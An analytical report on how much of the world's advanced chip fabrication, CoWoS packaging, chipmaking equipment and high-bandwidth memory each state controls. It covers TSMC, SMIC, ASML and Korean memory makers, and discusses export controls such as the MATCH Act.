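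The label given to SMIC's newest process, N+3, can change an estimate of coverage. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) classes it as 7 nm, while *SMIC, fason çip üretiminde TSMC ve Samsung’un ardından üçüncü sırada*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit, classes it as 5 nm. A count of capacity at 5 nm and finer would include China's best process only under the second label. Counting EUV capacity instead avoids this problem, because SMIC has no EUV lithography machines and is excluded under either label.

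Process names also don't indicate production volume. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm products on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did. But TSMC was already processing 50,000 to 60,000 2 nm wafers a month in the first half of that year, according to Taiwanese press reports relayed by Money.bg's *TSMC разширява агресивно производството на най-модерните си чипове*. A list of states with a 2 nm process would rank the United States, South Korea and Taiwan equally, whatever their output.

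A chipmaker can change its capacity at a given process without constructing a new building. TSMC is converting 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm chips and shifts work between its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines, according to UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*. Adding this year's 3 nm figure to last year's 5 nm figure may therefore count some equipment twice.

### Where to draw the line

*China, US Bolster Semiconductor Independence* (2023), by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, gives each state's share of fabrication capacity at several cutoffs for what counts as leading-edge. The figures are out of date, but they show clearly how much the shares depend on the cutoff.

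| Foundry capacity, 2023 | Taiwan | China | South Korea | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All processes | 46% | 26% | 12% | 6% | 2% |
| 16/14 nm and finer | 68% | 8% | 11% | 12% | Not given |
| EUV-generation processes | Nearly 80% | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |

A coalition of Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and Japan would have covered 66% of all foundry capacity, but at least 91% of capacity at 16/14 nm and finer. China would have been the largest state outside the coalition by total capacity, but a minor one at 16/14 nm and finer. The gap between the coalition's two shares will probably grow. The trade publication SemiMedia reports that IDC, another market research firm, expects China to overtake Taiwan in total foundry capacity by 2028, mostly by building fabs for older processes.

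TrendForce's *Foundry Capacity Market Share of Advanced Process to Decline in Taiwan, Korea* (2024) gives Taiwan 66% of 2024 foundry capacity at 16/14 nm and finer, South Korea 11%, the United States 10% and China 9%. The OECD's data are newer, from September 2025, and cover fabs of every kind. They sort capacity into seven ranges: below 6 nm, 6 to below 22, 22 to below 45, 45 to below 90, 90 to below 180, 180 to below 300, and 300 nm and above.

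These ranges are misleading without knowing what the fabs make. Almost 80% of South Korea's capacity falls between 6 and 22 nm, mainly because Samsung and SK Hynix produce ordinary memory chips in that range. Those fabs can't make processors. The OECD therefore also counts logic capacity separately, divided at 20 nm. China has the most logic capacity above 20 nm, with 4.23 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month compared with Taiwan's 2.48 million. Below 20 nm, Taiwan has 1.55 million, the United States 0.84 million and China 0.39 million.

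The OECD reports 48 fabs that can make this finer logic, with an average capacity of 72,000 wafers a month, so the world total should be about 3.46 million wafers a month. That gives Taiwan about 45%, the United States 24% and China 11%. The American share is more than twice TrendForce's, although the two sources' cutoffs, 20 nm and 16/14 nm, are almost the same. The difference is probably due to Intel, which makes chips mostly for its own products. A count of foundries leaves out much of Intel's capacity, which the OECD's count of all fabs includes. The foundry count is more informative for AI chips, because most of their designers depend on fabs that make chips for other companies.

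Neither line isolates the processes that current AI chips use. The best recent estimate for 5 nm and finer is by company. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC has 90% of world capacity, with a low case of 85% and a high case of 95%. It adapted the figure from analysts' estimates for advanced processes, some of which may include 7 nm. TSMC's shares of wider markets are much lower. It had 69.9% of foundry revenue in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026), and about 32% of all semiconductor manufacturing, according to Yole Group.

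### TSMC's plants in the United States

Converting TSMC's share into Taiwan's share by location requires subtracting what TSMC makes abroad at 5 nm and finer, which at present means its output in Arizona. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports that the first fab there was increasing its 4 nm production by July 2026 and contributing to profits. TSMC's 4 nm process is a version of its 5 nm process, so this fab's output counts as 5 nm or finer.

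TSMC's Arizona fab is supplying Apple with 100 million chips in a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). If each chip measures 100 mm² and 85% of them work, that takes about 15,000 wafers a month. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC produced about 325,000 wafers a month at 3 and 5 nm in late 2025, so Arizona would make up about 5% of that output. Taiwan's share would then be around 85% by fab location, compared with 90% by company headquarters. The Arizona figure is very rough, since Apple's chips may be smaller than 100 mm² and the fab may have other customers, but a 50% error would move Taiwan's share by only two or three percentage points.

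TSMC has finished building its second Arizona fab and plans to start high-volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). Reports differ on the fab's process: Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) gives 2 nm, while Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus* gives 3 nm. 3 nm is more likely, because Focus Taiwan also mentions three new 3 nm fabs but locates only two, both in Taiwan, so the third could be the one in Arizona. Equipment is due to arrive at a third Arizona fab in September 2027. *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (James, 2026) reports plans for at least four more fabs at 2 nm, which bring TSMC's total American commitment to $265 billion.

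All of these plants add to the American share under a location rule, but to Taiwan's under a headquarters rule. In 2023 TrendForce forecast that the United States would have 17% of advanced foundry capacity by 2027, with TSMC and Samsung accounting for more than half of that 17%. The American share by headquarters would then be below 8.5%, not counting any fabs that American companies own abroad.

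A coalition might also ask who runs a fab. TSMC is discussing using capacity at Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk's companies plan to build in Texas. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says the ownership is negotiable but TSMC would have to operate any fab it used. Musk intends Terafab to run its own facilities. Under Wei's terms, the fab could count as American by location and owner while TSMC's engineers controlled production. Taiwan's government may also have a say, since Taiwan has debated limits on how advanced TSMC's overseas fabs can be.

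In the most widely quoted forecast, TrendForce expects the United States to have about 28% of the world's advanced capacity by 2030 and Taiwan about 55%. SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025) reports the forecast but doesn't define "advanced". TrendForce's figures for 2023 and 2024 counted foundry capacity at 16/14 nm and finer. If the forecast uses the same definition, it counts a 14 nm wafer the same as a 2 nm wafer, and 28% may overstate the American share of the capacity that frontier AI chips will need by 2030.

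The forecast is also unstable. In March 2025 TrendForce (2025) expected only 22%, and neither number takes account of the commitment TSMC made in July 2026. On the OECD's data, the American share would reach about 29% if the main states complete all the fabs they have announced. That is close to the higher forecast but implies much less growth, because the OECD's count includes Intel's own production and so starts from 24%, whereas TrendForce's 2024 figure was 10%.

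New American fabs also tend to open with processes that are no longer TSMC's newest. TSMC began 2 nm production in Taiwan in late 2025 and plans to follow it with a process called A14 in 2028. The fab it has proposed for Texas would make 2 nm or finer chips from 2031, too late to count in the 2030 forecast. If that fab opened at 2 nm, it would be at least one generation behind TSMC's newest process. TSMC has 13 fabs and packaging plants under way in Taiwan and five or six abroad.

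### Packaging as a separate limit

A fab's wafers become AI chips only after advanced packaging. TSMC's CoWoS packaging process connects logic and memory dies through a thin layer of silicon wiring beneath them, and TSMC makes several of these layers on each separate CoWoS wafer. CoWoS capacity is therefore measured in wafers per month, like logic capacity, but the two kinds of wafer are not interchangeable.

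Epoch AI's AI Chip Components dataset calculates the wafers and memory used in AI chips from estimated sales by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, adjusted for unsold stock. It estimates that these four companies used about 87% of CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025 but only 10% of advanced logic capacity. These figures are slightly lower than those in Epoch AI's separate estimate for the same year, which assumes a longer delay between fabrication and sale. Both estimates leave out Huawei, Microsoft, Meta and several other designers, so AI's true share of CoWoS and advanced logic capacity is somewhat higher.

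Packaging was the tighter limit in late 2024 and early 2025. In those two quarters the four designers used 98% and 99% of the available CoWoS capacity. They used well under a tenth of the advanced logic wafers in 2024, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) notes that they could have obtained more by outbidding phone and computer makers. There was no comparable pool of CoWoS capacity for them to buy. TSMC then expanded CoWoS capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 a year later, and the four designers' share fell to between 83% and 86%.

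Epoch AI's estimates imply that the four companies used roughly 380,000 logic wafers and 560,000 packaging wafers in 2025. Each logic wafer needed about one and a half packaging wafers because a package has to fit memory beside the processor. A state that built a logic fab for AI chips would need even more packaging capacity, measured in wafers, to use it.

Nearly all CoWoS capacity is Taiwanese by company headquarters, but the share is lower if similar processes are included. In June 2025, DIGITIMES forecast that world capacity for CoWoS and similar processes would be 1.313 million wafers in 2026, with TSMC growing 26% to reach 88,000 wafers a month by the end of that year. If TSMC expanded steadily, it would have capacity for about 950,000 wafers over the year, or 72% of the total, leaving more than a quarter to other companies.

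The American company Intel offers one alternative to TSMC's packaging, a process called EMIB-T. Creative Strategies' *The GPU Tsunami* points out that a large cloud company can use EMIB-T without having Intel make the processor. A coalition without Taiwan might therefore replace some of TSMC's packaging before it could replace TSMC's logic chip production.

Logic capacity is becoming scarcer, however. Nvidia's Rubin generation moves to the 3 nm process, where AI chips compete with smartphone chips for wafers. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 10% for 2025, which also covered 5 nm and counted only four designers. Still, a designer that wants more 3 nm wafers will soon have few phone chips left to displace. SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of the 3 nm wafers now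 going to smartphones would make about 700,000 more Rubin chips.

### SMIC's advanced output

SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that can mass-produce logic chips at 7 nm, and estimates of its output differ by more than a factor of two. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts its capacity at 7 nm and finer at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, and calls this conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that all of China produced fewer than 20,000.

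Part of the gap could be the difference between capacity and output, but SMIC uses almost 94% of its capacity overall, so idle lines probably explain little of it. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* gives a range of 30,000 to 50,000 for everything at 22 nm and finer. SemiAnalysis's figure fits that range only if nearly all the capacity is at 7 nm.

| Estimate | What it counts | 12-inch wafers a month |
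|---|---|---|
| Nikkei, via TrendForce | Chinese output at about 7 nm and finer, early 2026 | Fewer than 20,000 |
| Tom's Hardware | Chinese capacity at 22 nm and finer, 2025 | 30,000–50,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and finer, end of 2025 | 45,000 |
| OECD, converted from 8-inch equivalents | Logic capacity finer than 20 nm in China, September 2025 | About 173,000 |

The OECD's figure differs greatly from the others. It includes foreign-owned fabs in China, and the OECD warns that its data on what each fab can make are incomplete, but neither seems enough to explain a gap of more than 120,000 wafers. The OECD's 11% for China is therefore better read as an upper limit.

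Planned capacity is as uncertain as present capacity. Nikkei's sources cite 100,000 wafers a month within one to two years, while SemiAnalysis expects 80,000 in 2027. UBS heard of a target of 150,000 to 160,000 by the end of 2027, according to a remark collected in Improve the News' *Will SMIC begin mass production of 5nm or 5nm class logic chips*.

Yields reduce all of these numbers. About one in five of the AI chips that SMIC makes for the Chinese designer Cambricon meets its specification, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026*. SMIC's newer N+3 process works well enough for Huawei's phones, but TechInsights judges it unsuitable for data centre chips, which are much larger and would have low yields (*Can China even build data center AI chips?*, 2026). SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that a Huawei AI chip takes about eight months from the start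 of the wafer to the finished package, so a decision to expand production takes most of a year to bring more chips to data centres.

Counting Huawei's chips doesn't reliably resolve these uncertainties. Many of the logic dies in the 910C reportedly came from TSMC, so sales of that chip overstate what China could fabricate itself. Epoch AI's components dataset doesn't help either, because its logic supply data cover only 5 nm and more advanced processes, and SMIC's main process for AI chips is 7 nm.

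The world produced roughly 360,000 wafers a month at 3 to 5 nm in late 2025. Even if SMIC's 7 nm wafers counted equally, they would make up only 5 to 11% of the combined total, so a coalition of every other producer would cover at least 89%. But most of those 360,000 wafers went into phones, computers and other products. The four American designers used only about 32,000 wafers a month for AI chips in 2025, which is within the range of estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity.

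If SMIC used all its advanced wafers for AI chips and 20% of the dies worked, compared with 65% at TSMC, it would have 20–40% as many working dies of a given size as the four American companies had in 2025. At 100,000 wafers a month and the same 20% yield, it would roughly match them. Each die would do less arithmetic than one of TSMC's, and SMIC also has to make phone chips. China would also need packaging and high-bandwidth memory for the dies, and US export controls have cut its supply of that memory.

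## Market share in chipmaking equipment

Even if a coalition has few fabs of its own, it can limit the building of new fabs elsewhere by controlling the machines that go into them. US firms sell the most chipmaking equipment, between 35% and 46% of the world total. The Netherlands sells only about a fifth, but this includes every EUV lithography machine, which has no good substitute yet.

### Sellers and buyers

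SEMI (2026), the trade association for chip equipment and materials suppliers, puts world sales of chipmaking equipment at $135.1 billion in 2025. Equipment for processing wafers in fabs made up about $117 billion of that, and the rest was equipment for testing, assembling and packaging chips. SEMI compiles the total from reports by its members and those of its Japanese counterpart, so the total may leave out some sales by firms that belong to neither.

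SEMI reports chipmaking equipment sales of $48.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than a year earlier. Sales in the first three quarters totaled about $126 billion, nearly as much as in all of 2025.

SEMI also publishes figures by region, but these show where the buyers are, so an analyst who wants shares by the seller's home state has to compile them from other sources. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* puts ASML's sales at $27.5 billion in a world market of $136.2 billion, or 20%.

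The main US firms are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Nikkei Asia's *U.S. chip tool makers eye Southeast Asia as China business shrinks*, from early 2023, put their combined share at around 35%. *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*, Nikkei Asia's analysis of 2025 trade, reports that the three firms had nearly $19 billion in sales in China, and that each made more than 30% of its sales there. Their combined sales that year were therefore below about $63 billion, or 46% of the market. Their true share is probably lower, since company revenue also includes servicing.

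Chinese firms make about a quarter of equipment sales in China. If they sell almost nothing abroad, that gives them about 9% of the world market. Japan and all smaller suppliers have the remaining 25 to 36%. This is consistent with older figures from the US International Trade Administration, whose *Semiconductors and Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Top Markets Report* (2016) put the US share at 47%, Japan's at 30% and the Netherlands' at 17% or more.

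The table sets these estimates beside the shares of purchases, which come from figures published by SEAJ (2026), the Japanese association.

| Region | Share of purchases, 2025 | Share of sales, by seller's headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| China | 37% | About 9% |
| North America | 8% | 35–46% (three US firms) |
| Europe | 2% | At least 20% (ASML alone) |
| Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and others | 53% | 25–36%, including smaller US and European firms |

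A coalition of North America and Europe would buy 10% of chipmaking equipment but sell at least 55% of it. Only its share as a seller is relevant to whether it could withhold machines.

### Shares by type of machine

A total in dollars combines sales of machines that cannot substitute for one another. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), breaks the market down using the 2024 revenue that companies reported to TechInsights.

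| Type of machine | What it does | Leading states | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Prints the circuit pattern | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% | Close to zero |
| Deposition | Adds thin films of material | United States 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11% | 7% |
| Dry etching | Cuts the pattern into the wafer | United States 59%, Japan 29% | 11% |
| Polishing | Flattens the wafer between steps | United States 60% | Almost 11% (2023) |
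| Advanced packaging | Fabrication steps within packaging | United States 65%, Japan 15% | 7% |
| Testing of linear and discrete chips | Checks simple components | China 69%, United States 16% | 69% |

Inspection and resist processing also matter for advanced chips. KLA leads in inspection, which finds defects while the wafer is still in production. Tokyo Electron leads in resist processing machines, which coat wafers with light-sensitive resist before lithography and develop it afterwards, so Japan has a strong position there too.

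A coalition of every state except the Netherlands and China would have about 70% of world equipment sales, but at most 21% of lithography sales and no sales of EUV machines. A coalition therefore needs the Netherlands to meet any EUV threshold above zero, even though the Netherlands ranks well behind the United States in total equipment sales.

Even individual segments can be too broad. Chinese firms have 7% of the deposition market, but they sell mostly simpler kinds of machine. They have 10% of the market for physical vapour deposition and less than 1% for atomic layer deposition, which builds a film one atomic layer at a time and is essential for the finest processes. In lithography, the one Chinese supplier that CSET mentions has 4% of the market for i-line machines, which are useful only for older chips.

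CSET's definition of advanced packaging tools also leaves out the machines that bond dies together, which it groups with ordinary bonding equipment. The 65% American share therefore doesn't apply to every machine that an AI chip packaging plant needs.

A country's share can also depend on whether companies are counted by owner or by location. China and Japan each have 35% of sales of dry stripping tools, which remove leftover resist. Most of China's share comes from Mattson Technology, a US-based company that a Beijing investor bought in 2016. Counting Mattson as American could reduce China's share to as little as 7%. The difference matters little here because the world spends only about $300 million a year on these tools, compared with $18.5 billion on dry etching.

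### Whether a refused buyer can find a substitute

A large market share gives a state leverage only if buyers it refuses to supply cannot find a working substitute soon enough. The substitute may be a rival's machine, an older machine used differently, or a machine that a firm in the buyer's own country has yet to develop.

The buyer's state also needs only enough machines for its own fabs, not for the whole world. In physical vapour deposition, for example, US firms have 86% of the world market and China's Naura has 10%. China bought 42% of all chipmaking equipment in 2024. If it bought the same share of these machines and Naura sold only at home, Naura met about a quarter of Chinese demand (10/42). Naura would have to grow roughly fourfold to replace every foreign supplier in China, assuming its machines were good enough.

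The Dutch government has barred ASML from selling extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to China since 2019. According to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, SMIC makes AI processors with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use light of a longer wavelength. To print fine patterns with these machines, a fab has to expose the same layer several times. Industry insiders put the resulting yield at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%.

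The repeated exposures also keep each wafer on the machines for longer. David Dai of the broker Bernstein thinks Chinese chipmakers can't shrink their chips any further with the tools they have. Seven years after the Dutch ban, China has a costly substitute for EUV at around 7 nm but no proven one for the processes TSMC now uses.

The Netherlands has less power over DUV machines. According to Nikkei Asia, only ASML and Japan's Canon and Nikon can produce commercially viable lithography machines. If the Netherlands alone stopped selling DUV machines to China, China could buy at least some of what it needed from Japan, so a coalition would want both states as members.

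YMTC, a Chinese maker of flash memory, is a good test of how long it takes to replace foreign tools with Chinese ones outside lithography. In 2022 the United States put it on the Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell to a company. By 2026 over half of its tools were reportedly Chinese, according to Goujon and colleagues. That is fast for an industry in which a fab must test every new machine for months, but YMTC had an advantage over SMIC because its memory stacks cells vertically, which depends mainly on etching and deposition and much less on advanced lithography.

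Chinese chipmaking machines may still need foreign parts. Kevin Kurland, a former US Commerce Department official, told Nikkei Asia that European and Japanese firms can supply many of the parts that Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List can no longer buy from the United States. A coalition that included these suppliers' countries could therefore have some control over the supply of machines that sales figures count as Chinese. If the United States acted alone, the business would mostly shift to suppliers in allied countries.

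### How fast Chinese toolmakers are growing

Chinese toolmakers have grown quickly from a small base. Naura had revenue of about $0.9 billion in 2020 and $4 billion in the first three quarters of 2025. Over the same five years, AMEC's revenue increased more than fivefold, and Piotech's about thirteenfold. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of equipment sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026.

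Export controls probably helped Chinese toolmakers, because Chinese fabs that can't rely on foreign suppliers have a reason to develop tools with local ones. According to Goujon and colleagues, the five leading foreign toolmakers' sales in China have fallen by about 3% a year since the second quarter of 2024, while those of the five leading Chinese firms have grown by 36% a year. In late 2025, Naura overtook Tokyo Electron and KLA to become China's third-largest supplier of equipment other than lithography.

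If all toolmakers followed those two trends, Chinese firms would outsell foreign ones in China after a little over three years. That extrapolation is generous because the easiest machines to replace come first, and Naura makes almost every type of tool except lithography. Charles Shi, an analyst at Needham, sees signs that profit margins are falling as Chinese firms undercut one another, which could leave them less to spend on research.

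Revenue growth is weak evidence of quality. An executive at a Taiwanese toolmaker told Nikkei Asia that there is a Chinese version of every foreign tool, material and component, though not necessarily one as durable or reliable. Chinese chipmakers still buy foreign machines when they can, which suggests that many domestic machines are adequate as a fallback but not yet preferred.

### $2 billion or $19 billion of American tools

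Estimates of how much American equipment China buys differ by a factor of more than nine. Chinese customs recorded about $2 billion of chipmaking tools shipped from the United States in 2025, down 34% from 2024 and the lowest since 2017. Yet Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA reported nearly $19 billion of revenue from China in their 2025 fiscal years.

Much of the difference comes from factories in Southeast Asia. Customs recorded $5.7 billion of tools from Singapore and $3.4 billion from Malaysia, which was more than double the 2024 figure. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped* reports that Lam's largest manufacturing site is in Penang, Malaysia. Applied Materials opened a $450 million plant in Singapore in 2024, and KLA has been expanding there.

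| What one counts as American | Value, 2025 | Share of China's equipment purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Tools shipped from the United States | About $2 billion | 4% |
| The same, plus all tools from Singapore and Malaysia | $11.1 billion | 23% |
| The three US firms' revenue from China | Nearly $19 billion | Up to 38% |

Even if every tool from Singapore and Malaysia were American, nearly $8 billion of the gap would remain. Some of that is probably servicing and software, which generate revenue without a machine crossing the border. The firms also ship from plants in other countries, and their fiscal years don't match the calendar year used in customs data. The 38% is therefore an upper limit for machines alone.

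Measuring market share by where equipment ships from distorts the trend even more than the level. Nikkei Asia reported in early 2023 that all three firms were moving staff or expanding production in Southeast Asia after the United States tightened its export controls in October 2022. America's share of China's purchases has since collapsed by this measure. But China remains one of the firms' largest markets when sales are counted by headquarters, and company leaders in the United States still decide what to sell there.

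Judging by customs data, an analyst would conclude that the United States had little left to withhold. Neither count is enough to determine what the US government can legally stop, because a machine built in Penang is outside US territory and the company that ships it may be a Malaysian subsidiary.

### Control through American technology

The United States can restrict sales of foreign-made chipmaking machines mainly through its foreign direct product rule. The rule covers goods made abroad if they are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. The goods must also be going to a destination or customer that the rule specifies. If a machine meets both conditions, the seller needs a US licence even if the machine never enters the United States.

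In December 2024 the US Commerce Department applied a version of the rule to advanced chipmaking equipment for China. It covers machines that contain even one chip made with American technology, and nearly all modern ones do, because almost every fab uses some American tools. The department exempted exports from the Netherlands, Japan and a number of other allies, but not from Singapore or Malaysia. The advanced tools that Lam makes in Penang, Malaysia, therefore count as American if measured by legal reach, while ASML's machines from the Netherlands depend mainly on Dutch law.

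In 2023 the Netherlands extended its export controls beyond EUV machines to the most capable DUV machines, and Japan introduced export licensing for advanced equipment. These rules apply whatever a machine contains, so they would still work if ASML or Tokyo Electron removed every American part. Dutch and Japanese customs officers and courts can also enforce them locally, whereas a purely American rule would have to rely on penalties against a foreign company, such as cutting it off from US suppliers.

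National licensing also lets each government decide how strictly to control exports, and the US Congress is trying to narrow that discretion. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the proposed MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to adopt comparable restrictions, with a possible 90-day extension. If talks failed and further delay would materially harm US security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict certain foreign-made equipment. The bill covers immersion DUV machines, which print through a film of water to achieve finer patterns.

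The Dutch government opposes the MATCH Act. Foreign minister Tom Berendsen said in November 2026 that he was focused on making sure the bill would not pass. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. Toolmakers use revenue from China to fund research, so a ban could also weaken the lead that makes their machines hard to replace. In early December, Congress had not decided whether to attach the bill to the annual defence budget.

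How much chipmaking equipment the United States covers through its laws depends on whether one counts only what it controls now or also what it could claim to control. The broader count could include most Dutch and Japanese machines, even if neither country joined a coalition. But a US claim that the Netherlands resists is less useful than Dutch membership, because Washington would need Dutch cooperation to check what ASML's engineers do in Chinese fabs.

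### Machines that China already has

Market share measures a year's equipment sales, but a fab can use its machines for many years. China spent about $99 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024 and 2025, or 39% of the world total. Chinese firms accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024, as they bought DUV machines ahead of possible restrictions. Hindustan Times reports an estimate that Chinese fabs now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

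A total ban on new sales would leave all 340 machines in place. ASML expects China's share of its sales to fall from 29.1% in 2025 to about 20% in 2026, but the number of its machines in China will still rise. A falling share of sales means that Chinese fabs are adding foreign machines more slowly relative to the rest of the world, not that they are losing capacity.

Suppliers keep some control over machines they have already sold, because the machines need servicing. Lithography machines need spare parts, software updates and regular adjustment, and ASML's engineers help keep downtime low. Goujon and colleagues expect advanced tools in Chinese fabs to degrade and eventually fail without this support. The MATCH Act would require licences for repairs and updates at designated Chinese plants, with a policy of denying licence applications.

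How quickly a service ban would reduce output is uncertain. Chinese chipmakers already take consumable parts from one machine to repair another, according to an industry executive who spoke to Nikkei Asia, so the number of working machines would shrink gradually. Fabs could also set aside spare parts during the eight months that allies would be given to comply.

A ban might also help China learn to build lithography machines. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography specialist, expects the machines would pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company trying to enter the business. Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff, take machines apart and study their data. If Aishengna learned to maintain the machines, ASML would lose control over them even if the Netherlands later allowed ASML to resume servicing.

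## High-bandwidth memory output

South Korean companies sell about 83% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Micron of the United States sells nearly all the rest. Micron makes its HBM mainly in Taiwan and Japan, so the American share falls from 18% to almost nothing when HBM is counted by where it is made. China has about a tenth of the wider memory market but makes hardly any HBM, and this shortage is the main limit on how many AI chips Huawei can make.

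### Why AI chips need stacked memory

HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. A memory maker prints DRAM dies on a wafer and tests each one. According to 3DTested's *Micron to expand production of HBM3E memory across the world*, the maker then stacks eight or twelve good dies on a base die and connects them with through-silicon vias, wires that run vertically through the silicon. In the finished chip package, thousands of short wires carry data between the stacks and the processor.

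Stacking is hard because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer of a twelve-layer stack comes out right 97% of the time, 69% of the stacks work (0.97¹²). At 90% per layer, only 28% do.

The processor needs this memory because a language model generates one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to read the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) from memory again. Nvidia's B300 reads 8 terabytes a second, so if it holds 100 gigabytes of weights, it can read them all 80 times a second.

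Huawei's Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. The 950DT uses HBM and reads 4 terabytes a second, enough for 40 passes through the weights. The 950PR probably uses something close to ordinary phone memory and reads 1.6 terabytes a second, enough for only 16. A faster processor wouldn't help the 950PR here, because memory speed is the limit. Epoch AI notes that Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage in which a model processes a user's prompt, which needs more arithmetic for each byte read.

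### Shares by firm and by state

Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives each firm's share of HBM revenue by quarter. The last column adds the shares of the two South Korean firms.

| Quarter | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron | South Korea, by headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 64% | 15% | 21% | 79% |
| Q3 2025 | 56% | 23% | 21% | 79% |
| Q4 2025 | 57% | 22% | 21% | 79% |
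| Q1 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% | 79% |
| Q2 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% | 83% |

The last quarter's shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Samsung more than doubled its share in a year, mostly by taking share from SK Hynix, but South Korea's share barely moved. A coalition without South Korea covers at most 18% of HBM by headquarters.

The broker Bernstein estimates the HBM sales of the two South Korean firms for the third quarter of 2026 at $8.7 billion for Samsung, up 33% on the previous quarter, and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix, up 11% (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). That would put Samsung ahead for the first time in the current boom.

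Most of this change in the lead comes from switching between two estimates. Bernstein uses export records from the South Korean regions where each firm makes or packages its HBM, and its growth rates imply that SK Hynix and Samsung were already almost level in the second quarter. Counterpoint Research estimated that SK Hynix sold 50% more than Samsung in that quarter. If Bernstein's growth rates are applied to Counterpoint Research's shares, SK Hynix still leads, and South Korea's combined share is between 79% and 85%, assuming that Micron's HBM sales grew by 0% to 50%.

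### Where Micron makes its HBM

Fortune (January 2025) reported that Micron designs its HBM and develops the manufacturing process in the United States, fabricates the memory in Japan, and does the advanced packaging and testing in Taiwan. Other reports describe a larger role for Taiwan. TrendForce, citing a 2024 Nikkei report, says Micron's largest HBM site is in Taichung, and 3DTested says that site both makes and stacks the DRAM dies. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Micron's most advanced memory fab* confirms that Micron processes DRAM wafers in Taichung and Taoyuan, but not how many of them are used for HBM.

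According to all the reports, little of the production takes place in the United States. Micron has had some production lines at its headquarters in Boise, Idaho, but they were for research and verification. It also planned to start operations in 2026 at a new HBM packaging plant in Singapore, which would take over some of Taiwan's share of the stacking.

| Counting rule, Q2 2026 | South Korea | United States | Taiwan, Japan and Singapore |
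|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's headquarters | 83% | 18% | 0% |
| Where the DRAM dies are made | About 83% | Close to 0% | About 18%, in Taiwan and Japan |
| Where the dies are stacked | About 83% | Close to 0% | About 18%, mainly in Taiwan |

The location figures assume that Samsung and SK Hynix make all their HBM in South Korea. Both also run large memory plants in China, but Bernstein treats the South Korean sites as the source of their HBM.

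A coalition of the United States and South Korea covers nearly all HBM output by headquarters but only about 83% by location. A coalition of South Korea, Taiwan and Japan covers 83% by headquarters and nearly all by location. South Korea is pivotal under both rules, while the United States matters mainly under the headquarters rule and Taiwan mainly under the location rule.

Coverage is different again when measured by legal reach. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the United States bars Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron from selling HBM to China. For sales to China, then, American law covers everything in Counterpoint Research's table, including the four-fifths that South Korean firms sell.

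### Revenue, bits and generations

Revenue shares depend on prices, and HBM prices have not followed those of other memory. Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) reports that HBM was cheaper in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, because the price of the existing generation, HBM3E, fell while its successor, HBM4, was delayed. Meanwhile, ordinary DRAM prices soared. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) expects HBM prices to rise steeply in 2027 as HBM4 makes up more of the total.

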